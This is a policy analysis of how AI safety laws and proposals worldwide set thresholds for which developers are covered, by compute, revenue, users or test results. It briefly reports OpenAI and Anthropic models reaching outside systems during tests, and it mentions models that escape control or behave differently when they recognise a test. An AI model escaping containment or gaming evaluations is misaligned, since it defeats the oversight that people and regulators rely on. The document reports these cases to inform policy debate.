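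Counting only AI revenue fixes a problem in California's law, which could treat a rich university or a retail chain as a large frontier developer because of income unrelated to AI. But Anthropic doesn't define "AI-derived", and its scope provisions have no rule on affiliates. Suppose a group with $700 million in AI sales and a $400 million research budget puts its training in one subsidiary and its sales in another. The subsidiary that trains models would fall below both size thresholds.

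The proposed penalties also work badly for a lab that has no revenue and is covered only because of its spending, since they would "scale with global annual revenue". To fine such a lab, a legislature would need to set a minimum fine or base the fine on spending.

### Whether the leaked bill keeps the size test

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The draft appears to keep the framework's compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that it classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems.

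The evidence on the size test is indirect and doesn't show which of the draft's duties depend on company size. The spokesperson's statement suggests the test is still there. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, also assumes it is, but takes the figures from the framework.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a court deciding whether to block a model to consider the harm to "the frontier developer", according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). In the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, that term means anyone above the compute threshold, whatever the company's size. If Anthropic's draft uses the term in the same way, a court could block a small company's model even if the size test exempts the company from the reports and evaluations.

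### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft the day after it leaked. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to bear, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, which puts the proposed threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

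The argument is strongest when applied to future costs. A well-funded start-up can already afford the $12 million or so for a run of 10^25 operations, and more will be able to as computing gets cheaper. Much of the compliance work is the same for small and large companies, because both need an evaluator, a security programme and a risk report twice a year. A rule written by one established company would then give established companies an advantage over their challengers.

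If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it. Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of $47 billion in mid-2026 according to Evans (2026), would spend about 0.01 percent. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it.

The size test would exempt that start-up. If the draft contains the framework's version of the test, it covers hardly any start-ups except a few very well-funded labs. 陈 counts only five companies that meet that version today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count is probably slightly too low, because Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and have very large AI budgets.

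Sacks's argument is stronger for companies that grow. A company that sells a coding assistant, has $40 million in revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations for about $25 million would be exempt at first. Once its revenue reached $600 million, Anthropic's test would cover it, even though its model took a fiftieth of the compute of the leading ones. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would still not cover it.

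More companies will end up in this position as software firms build AI into everything they sell. Most of their revenue may then count as AI-derived, and training a model above 10^25 operations will be a modest expense for them, so the test could cover many established software companies. It still wouldn't cover most of Silicon Valley, because a company that only uses other developers' models is exempt however large it becomes.

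If the draft has dropped the size test, Sacks is also right about start-ups, because any company that could afford a $12 million training run would be covered.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has published an argument that answers Sacks, though it wasn't addressed to him. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. The framework's size test follows the same reasoning.

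Sacks asked in his post whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. Anthropic instead bases its thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". If a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer because other companies have trained larger ones. Anthropic adds in its framework that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

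This answer is reasonable in principle, but the framework's section on scope gives no test results or examples to show that danger begins near 10^25 rather than 10^26. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the size test, because if a model at that level is dangerous, it is still dangerous when a company with $100 million in revenue develops it.

The framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, so the agency could recommend a higher compute threshold if the rule began to cover harmless models. The leaked draft may be less flexible. Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the department can't change the compute threshold either, Sacks's long-run prediction becomes more plausible.

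### The objection from safety advocates

Safety advocates criticised the same draft for doing too little. Their main complaint concerns the government's power to block a model, which has its own narrow trigger. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could use this power only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

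Even then, the Commerce Department could not stop the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

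All these conditions must hold before the government can block a model, so each one can only reduce the number of models it can block. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives good instructions for making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying to use them. The possible harm is large enough and comes from a listed source, but the developer could argue that it isn't imminent. The model would stay available while the court considered the point, unless the judge granted a temporary order.

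The FRONTIER Act has a similar harm threshold, but under it the suspension comes before the hearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that blocking has to work this way because some AI accidents can't be undone. This seems right for a model that might be about to escape or help with an attack, because people could die if a government wrongly delays, whereas it can compensate a developer for the weeks of revenue lost to a wrongful suspension.

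The advocates also doubt that the department would learn about dangerous models in time. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must report it within 72 hours, but the developer may choose and pay the evaluator, and the evaluator can certify its own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned of the same problem in June, and its framework suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

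The June framework also left more open when the agency could block a model. Its possible grounds included a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It presented court enforcement as one of several possible limits on the agency's power. The draft's power to block models is therefore much narrower than the framework would have allowed. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

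Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but courts shouldn't demand so much proof that the government could never use it in an emergency. He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. He also said that the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

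Mowshowitz answers that even workplace-safety law lets the government obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also objects to the comparison, arguing that workplace dangers are ordinary risks that a court can weigh against benefits. Cimino's argument about abuse still has some merit, since an official who can stop a company's main product overnight can also threaten to do so for political reasons. A short suspension would deal with both worries if it lapsed unless a court confirmed it. The June framework had already suggested something similar.

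The two camps' objections are compatible, because a bill could burden many companies and still be unable to stop the one dangerous model. Sacks objects to the reports, evaluations and security work that every covered developer would have to keep up. The safety advocates' objection concerns an order that perhaps no developer would ever receive.

### State laws and the Massachusetts bill

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, although Cimino says states could keep their whistleblower laws. This could reduce the number of developers with any duties. For example, a lab that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $800 million a year and has no revenue must currently report serious incidents under California law. If the draft keeps the framework's size test for incident reports, the lab would lose that duty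 and gain no federal one.

Massachusetts has a bill with similar size tests, but it has not become law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counts it among the state bills built around published safety frameworks, so the draft would probably override much of it too. How the Massachusetts bill would treat a lab like SSI depends, as in Anthropic's proposal, on whether heavy spending is enough by itself or the lab also needs revenue.

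Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft doesn't meet that standard. According to Stanciuc, the company has admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. Cimino says the new version will make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

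### Which of the six kinds of developer are bound

Because the draft's size test is uncertain, the table shows the result with and without one.

| Developer | 10^25 operations AND (revenue OR spending) | 10^25 operations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | bound | bound |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | bound | bound |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | bound if it spends more than $1 billion a year and has a model above 10^25 | bound once it has a model above 10^25 |
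| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | bound only if they pass the revenue or spending test | bound for any model above 10^25 |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | exempt | exempt, if only its own compute counts |
| University groups | exempt | exempt, unless one pays for a run of about $12 million |

SSI has raised about $12 billion, if the press reports of Nvidia's investment are right. It would meet the spending test if it spent that money evenly over ten years, and it will probably spend it much faster because it plans to multiply its compute by ten in one year.

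The size test matters most to Mistral. Its 2024 model is probably already above the compute threshold, so only low revenue and spending could exempt it. DeepSeek has another way to stay exempt, because a developer that trains strong models with little compute and money can remain below both the compute and spending thresholds.

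## China's registration rule and tests based on user numbers

China's rule on generative AI applies to any company that offers a service to the public, with no threshold for compute or company size. A company that does not offer its model to the public has no obligations under this rule, however capable the model is.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the rule with six other government bodies in July 2023. An English translation is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

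### Who the Interim Measures cover

Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology but don't offer it to the mainland public. The word "use" extends the exemption beyond research, so a bank whose staff work with its own chatbot is outside the rule. The law firm Han Kun (2023) likewise reads the Measures as excluding internal applications.

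Selling access through an API counts as providing a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

All providers have duties about training data, illegal content, privacy and complaints. Under Article 17, services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't define that phrase, which predates the chatbot boom. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview of China's AI rules, lists the same condition in the country's 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms.

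Most of these duties concern what the public sees. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false information, and no article mentions weapons design or loss of control. Public release is a nearly ideal trigger for controlling such content, because text can sway public opinion only if people outside the company read it. Covering small companies fits that aim, since a small app can have many readers. A law against catastrophic accidents that used the same trigger would cover small companies unnecessarily.

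### Filing a model, registering an app

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the full procedure "dual filing". A company files its algorithm with the central CAC and separately files the generative AI service through the provincial office. A national standards committee has also published detailed safety requirements for such services. These include an assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

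Apps that call a model somebody else has already filed go through the lighter procedure, which only requires registration with the local CAC office. Once an app is running, it must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing number, or its own registration number.

A company that fine-tunes a model can't use the lighter procedure. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign apps enter the Chinese market, says that full filing applies to models a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. The start-up in the earlier sections, which fine-tuned an open-weight model on legal documents, would therefore need a full filing if its public service met the Article 17 test. Under the EU's one-third rule, it would take on a model provider's duties only if it used 5,000 times as much compute.

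The start-up could avoid most of this work by calling a large company's filed model instead of running its own copy. So the lighter procedure, which is meant to spare small firms, also gives them a reason to depend on larger ones.

### Who is on the register

By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps, according to the latest official count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026). The earlier totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina.

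| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Apps are now joining faster than models. In September and October 2026, companies registered 224 apps and filed 133 services.

Some of the filed services are well known. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) mentions DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple has extended its filing to tablets and laptops. According to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total. National Business Daily's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 108 registered apps in Guangdong, the southern province that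 includes Shenzhen.

These notices don't give the companies' sizes, so the evidence that many are small is indirect. Only a handful of developers worldwide meet the size tests in the American proposals, while China's register has 2,200 entries. The 955 registered apps run on models that were already on file, so a compute threshold would hardly ever cover the companies behind the apps. Some of these companies are surely large, and one company can have several entries, but the number of small firms is very likely in the hundreds.

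The register is still short compared with the industry. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months alone. Many of them probably sell only to other businesses or have launched nothing yet. Others may be operating without a filing, but the totals don't show how many companies are in each group.

### New Chinese rules in 2026

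The CAC still files services under the 2023 text, but since 15 July 2026 separate rules have also applied to services that imitate a human companion. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider of such a service must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A provider below both thresholds therefore still has to submit the first assessment, but not the second.

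The companies behind three of China's largest chatbots responded by removing a feature. ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would close the user-built AI characters in Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had closed a similar feature in Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks, since nobody knows exactly what counts as continuing emotional interaction. These companies were rich enough to pay for an assessment, so the uncertainty was probably the bigger problem.

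The episode shows that a company can easily escape a deployment trigger by withdrawing the feature and keeping the model. A developer that has passed a compute threshold can't escape that way, because it can't undo the training run.

China may also rewrite its general law on internet services. A July 2026 draft adds a section on AI that deals partly with major safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft is still about online information services, so it seems unlikely to cover a model that a company uses only in-house.

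### South Korea's test for foreign companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree uses size to decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives three thresholds for a company with no address or office there:

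- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms. A company of any size must also appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct something.

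The second threshold would bind a foreign start-up with $7 million in AI sales, so IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* seems to overstate its case when it argues that these thresholds shield "all but the largest global tech giants". The criticism would be fairer if only sales in Korea counted, but the published summaries limit only the user count to Korea. A tech giant with an office in Seoul, meanwhile, doesn't need a representative.

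The test makes more sense as a way to give the ministry someone to contact. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the representative's tasks are mostly to submit safety results and to request rulings on whether a product is "high-impact". A company that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, but the ministry has said it will delay most fines and investigations for at least a year.

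A separate duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have a broad, serious effect on people's basic rights. The Act defines a developer as someone who both develops AI and provides it, so a lab that provides nothing appears to be exempt even from this duty, however much compute it uses.

### Counting monthly users in the United States

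Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI at the White House, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* as a model for the US Congress (Ball, 2025). The proposal uses both a user test and a spending test, and attaches a different duty to each.

The user test applies to a developer with at least 25 million monthly active users in the United States, averaged over 12 months, if minors could foreseeably use its products. The developer would have to publish a "model behavior specification", a document that sets out how its AI should behave and what protects children. Developers of language models made mainly for children would have to publish one regardless of how many users they have.

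Averaging users over 12 months delays the duty to publish. A chatbot that launched with 60 million monthly users would take five months to reach an average of 25 million (5 × 60 million ÷ 12). Its developer would then have 120 days to publish, so the document could appear nine months after launch.

The count includes only people who sign in to the developer's own system or call it through an API. It therefore leaves out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, as does the EU's count of registered business users.

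The second duty depends on research spending, not user numbers. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months must publish a safety framework, including its procedures for risks from "internal uses of the developer's models". A lab with no customers may therefore have to publish a framework, while a developer with a popular app but little research spending needs only the behaviour document. This division seems sensible, because the number of users is a fair measure of how many children a chatbot could harm but doesn't indicate whether an unreleased model could escape.

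### Models that never leave the company

A developer's engineers can use a new model for months before its public launch. Under a trigger based only on deployment, no duties apply during that time, and none ever apply if the company never releases the model. A pause with such a trigger would stop sales but let research continue, so a lab could end the pause with a much stronger model than it had at the start.

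Defenders of deployment triggers can reply that a model mostly has to be released before it can harm the public. Someone who wants help making a weapon has to be able to use the model, and a chatbot can't mislead voters who have never seen it. Release also increases the number of users, and so the chance that one of them has bad intentions. A developer can still fix an unreleased model quietly, and rules on early research would slow down work that may never be released.

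This reply is largely right for propaganda, fraud and most kinds of misuse, although someone could steal a model before its release. It is much weaker for accidents in which the model itself does the damage. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside systems in July 2026, the companies were running tests rather than serving customers, so a trigger like China's would not have covered what happened. Both companies also sell models to the public, but that would have made no difference, because the Chinese rule's main duties apply to the service a company offers.

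These cases disprove the claim that a model can't harm outsiders until its developer releases it. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, since breaking into computer systems is far less severe than causing mass casualties, and a few incidents can't show how often internal use goes wrong. But they show that the boundary between a test and the outside world can fail at two of the best-funded labs.

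Lawmakers can keep deployment triggers for consumer products and close the gap by adding a separate trigger for internal use, as Ball's spending test does. The FRONTIER Act would require the larger developers it covers to report regularly on the risks of internal use. Deciding when internal use begins is harder. If every test during training counted, a developer would have to report even on models it discards the next day.

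### Which of the six kinds of developer are bound

| Developer | China's Interim Measures | Korean local representative | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | only for services offered to the mainland public | yes, unless they have an office in Korea | both documents, almost certainly |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | only for services offered to the mainland public | yes, unless they have an office in Korea | safety framework; behaviour document if they pass 25 million US users |
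| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | exempt | exempt | safety framework once it has spent $1 billion in 36 months |
| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | DeepSeek has filed; Mistral only if it serves the mainland public | if they pass any one of the three thresholds and have no office in Korea | only if they pass the spending or user test |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | full filing if its public service can influence opinion | only if foreign, with about $6.6 million in AI revenue or many Korean users | exempt, unless its model is mainly for children |
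| University groups | exempt until they offer a service to the public | exempt in practice | exempt in practice |

China's rule treats the start-up and SSI the opposite way from most of the American rules. A Chinese lab like SSI could train the country's largest model without filing anything, while a small company would need a security assessment before launching a public chatbot. DeepSeek is bound because it runs its own chatbot. If it only published its models' parameters, the filing duty would probably fall on the companies that turned them into services.

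## Test results as the trigger: the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the White House restrictions of 2026

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and compute, revenue and user numbers are all proxies for that. The alternative is to test the model and use the result to decide which developers are bound. A US Senate bill and a 2026 executive order both move in this direction. The bill would make developers submit models to the Department of Energy, and the order lets the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered". In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measurement that developers could take while a model is still in training.

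### Who tests a model, and what result blocks it

A law triggered by test results has to specify who must hand over a model, who tests it and which result stops it. Choosing that result is difficult. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test how much a model helps with biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

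Suppose a law blocks any model that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Testers recruit 200 volunteers and give half of them the model. Of the 100 with the model, 25 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. The rise is 15 points, so the model seems to fail. But with groups this small, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points, so the true rise could be between 5 and 25. Groups of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 12 and 18, but would cost ten times as much. The law therefore also has to specify whether a model is blocked when the result is unclear.

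Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of tests as they improve, which would make a good result less reassuring for the most capable models.

### Why a test needs another test in front of it

An agency can't run a trial like that on every model, so it needs a simpler way to choose which ones to evaluate, using facts available before the evaluation. Compute is the usual choice, but an official's judgement or a quick automated benchmark could also work.

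A model is then blocked only if it meets the entry test and fails the evaluation. The evaluation reduces over-inclusion by clearing harmless models that met the entry test, but dangerous models that didn't meet it are not evaluated. If the entry test is based on compute, the low-cost lab from the first section would escape this rule too.

Some of the best-known models may also escape testing. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An entry threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude those models, however alarming their test results might have been.

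### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill uses the same entry test, defining an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

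Unlike California's definition, this one isn't limited to foundation models, so it would cover a model trained only on virus genomes if the model used enough compute. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which might not use compute at all, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The duty would begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run. On request, the developer would have to hand over what the programme needs, which could include the code, the training data and the model's parameters. The tests would be classified, and the testers would have to try to break the model's safeguards at least as hard as a sophisticated attacker would.

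No one may deploy an advanced system without complying with these duties. The bill defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the developer, and it expressly includes open-source release. Open-weight developers therefore don't get the kind of relief that the EU gives them below its upper tier. This makes sense for a testing rule, since only a test before release could prevent harm from a model that anyone can download.

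The AI Risk Evaluation Act does not exempt developers based on size. A company with ten employees, a university and Google would all have the same duties for a model above the Act's threshold, and would face the same minimum fine of $1 million for each day of violation. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in about $109 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 1 percent of its daily revenue. A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue would owe a full year's revenue after five days.

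If a start-up fine-tunes someone else's model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, its duties depend on whether it "substantially modifies" the model. The bill sets no figure for this, such as the EU's one third. The start-up might also be unable to supply the original training data, because it never had them. If the original model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the start-up is exempt.

### What the bill does with a bad result

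The AI Risk Evaluation Act doesn't let the department block a model's release because of its test results. The department sends the developer a report on the risks it found and recommends precautions, but the bill doesn't require the developer to follow them. A developer that had taken part and handed over what the department asked for could release its model even if it failed every test.

The text doesn't clearly require the tests to finish before release either. It sets no deadline for them, and developers comply by participating and supplying materials. The department might argue that a developer who releases a model during testing has stopped participating, and the developer could reply that it is still answering every request. Most companies would probably wait for the tests to finish, because the minimum fine is $1 million a day.

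So compute triggers the duties, and refusing to cooperate triggers the ban on release. The test results matter later, in the plan for permanent oversight that the Secretary must send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan has to recommend licensing requirements and certification procedures based on what the tests found. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the demand for information, backed by fines, already makes the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and that active regulation would be certain to follow. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, which is a practical problem for a programme that has to test the most advanced models against expert attackers.

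If Congress did make licences depend on the test results, it would need narrower definitions. The tests are supposed to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that definition covers a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when told to write one. Hardly any model could pass a test that counted this as failure. The definition also includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no laboratory test of a single model could measure.

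Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors for the bill and no action since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends. Its ideas may survive, because a much larger draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a part whose headings match the bill's main sections.

### The White House order of June 2026

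While the bill was pending, the Trump administration set up a testing scheme without a statute. According to the consultancy EY, it announced agreements on 5 May 2026 with several leading developers, who would voluntarily give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's main mechanism as a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models".

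A draft of the order had given the government 90 days to review such models. PPC Land reports that the signed order cut the period to 30 days after objections from industry and from David Sacks, who later attacked Anthropic's draft bill.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model falls under the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the benchmarking behind that decision may be classified. Two months after the order, the administration had developed the framework but did not plan to publish it, so most of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

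By the end of June the White House was also pushing for limits on the newest models from two companies. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported growing criticism of what looked like an abrupt change of policy. The clearest account came in July, when Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

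Both companies already limited these models to selected partners. Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Under the new arrangement, the government had to approve the partner lists. The restriction therefore affected would-be users as much as developers, since the government could reject a security firm that Anthropic was willing to accept.

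The legal basis for this is unclear. A voluntary framework gives the government no obvious power to refuse a partner. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that. Companies may comply anyway, because the government buys their products and can regulate them. It is also unclear which test results, if any, led officials to act, or whether they asked the same of Google and Meta.

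It is also unclear when, or whether, the government gave up its say over the partner lists. The restrictions did not stop new releases for long, if at all. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post from that month in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that labs had agreed under a White House accord to develop safety standards.

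### Acting without a written trigger

When only the government can tell whether a trigger has been met, the rule binds whichever company officials choose. A developer can't tell before training whether its model will be covered, the way it can with a compute threshold. It can't easily show that officials made a mistake, and it can't tell whether they treated a rival the same way. An official could use the power to punish a company for its politics, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a real finding.

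Smaller and open-source labs also worry that the framework will entrench the dominant firms, since only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. A restriction that burdens a company can still help it if the company also advises officials on which developers to restrict next.

The government has a reasonable case too. Officials who act on demonstrated ability can single out a model that is unusually good at hacking, which no compute threshold does, and they can act within weeks. They also have good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models to look weak on published questions, and a foreign intelligence service might learn from detailed results which model is most worth stealing.

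The administration could keep its test questions secret and still publish the rule, just as an examination board publishes the syllabus and pass mark but keeps the questions secret until the exam. It could say which abilities it tests for, what result leads to a restriction, who decides, and how a company can appeal, in a closed hearing if necessary. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least require a written finding and offer a hearing.

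### Perplexity, and OpenAI's proposal to use it as a limit

The trigger in OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, would be a single number. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. To measure progress, the post points to perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

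Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that in a passage of four tokens, the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses:

(2 × 4 × 2 × 4)^(1/4) = 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83

The model's perplexity was 2.83, meaning that its average uncertainty equaled that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower is better for this number too, and it is 1.04 for the weaker model here and 0.69 for the better one.

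OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732, where lower is better. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40 percent for GPT-4o to 48 percent for the unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before.

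*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI's November model is two and a half to four months away from that range. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for the current practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

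The main advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can measure it during pre-training, before there is a finished model to test, and stop when the score reaches the limit. It also remains useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks, which stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly.

The proposal still lacks a number for the first limit, and no one knows how dangerous a given score is. Pachocki admits he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Altman has said that the limits can rise as confidence in safety grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A limit that moves only after a definite milestone would still bind, so Downes (2026) goes too far in saying that this amounts to having no limits, in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post. But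 so far OpenAI has not named such a milestone.

### Kaplan's reply

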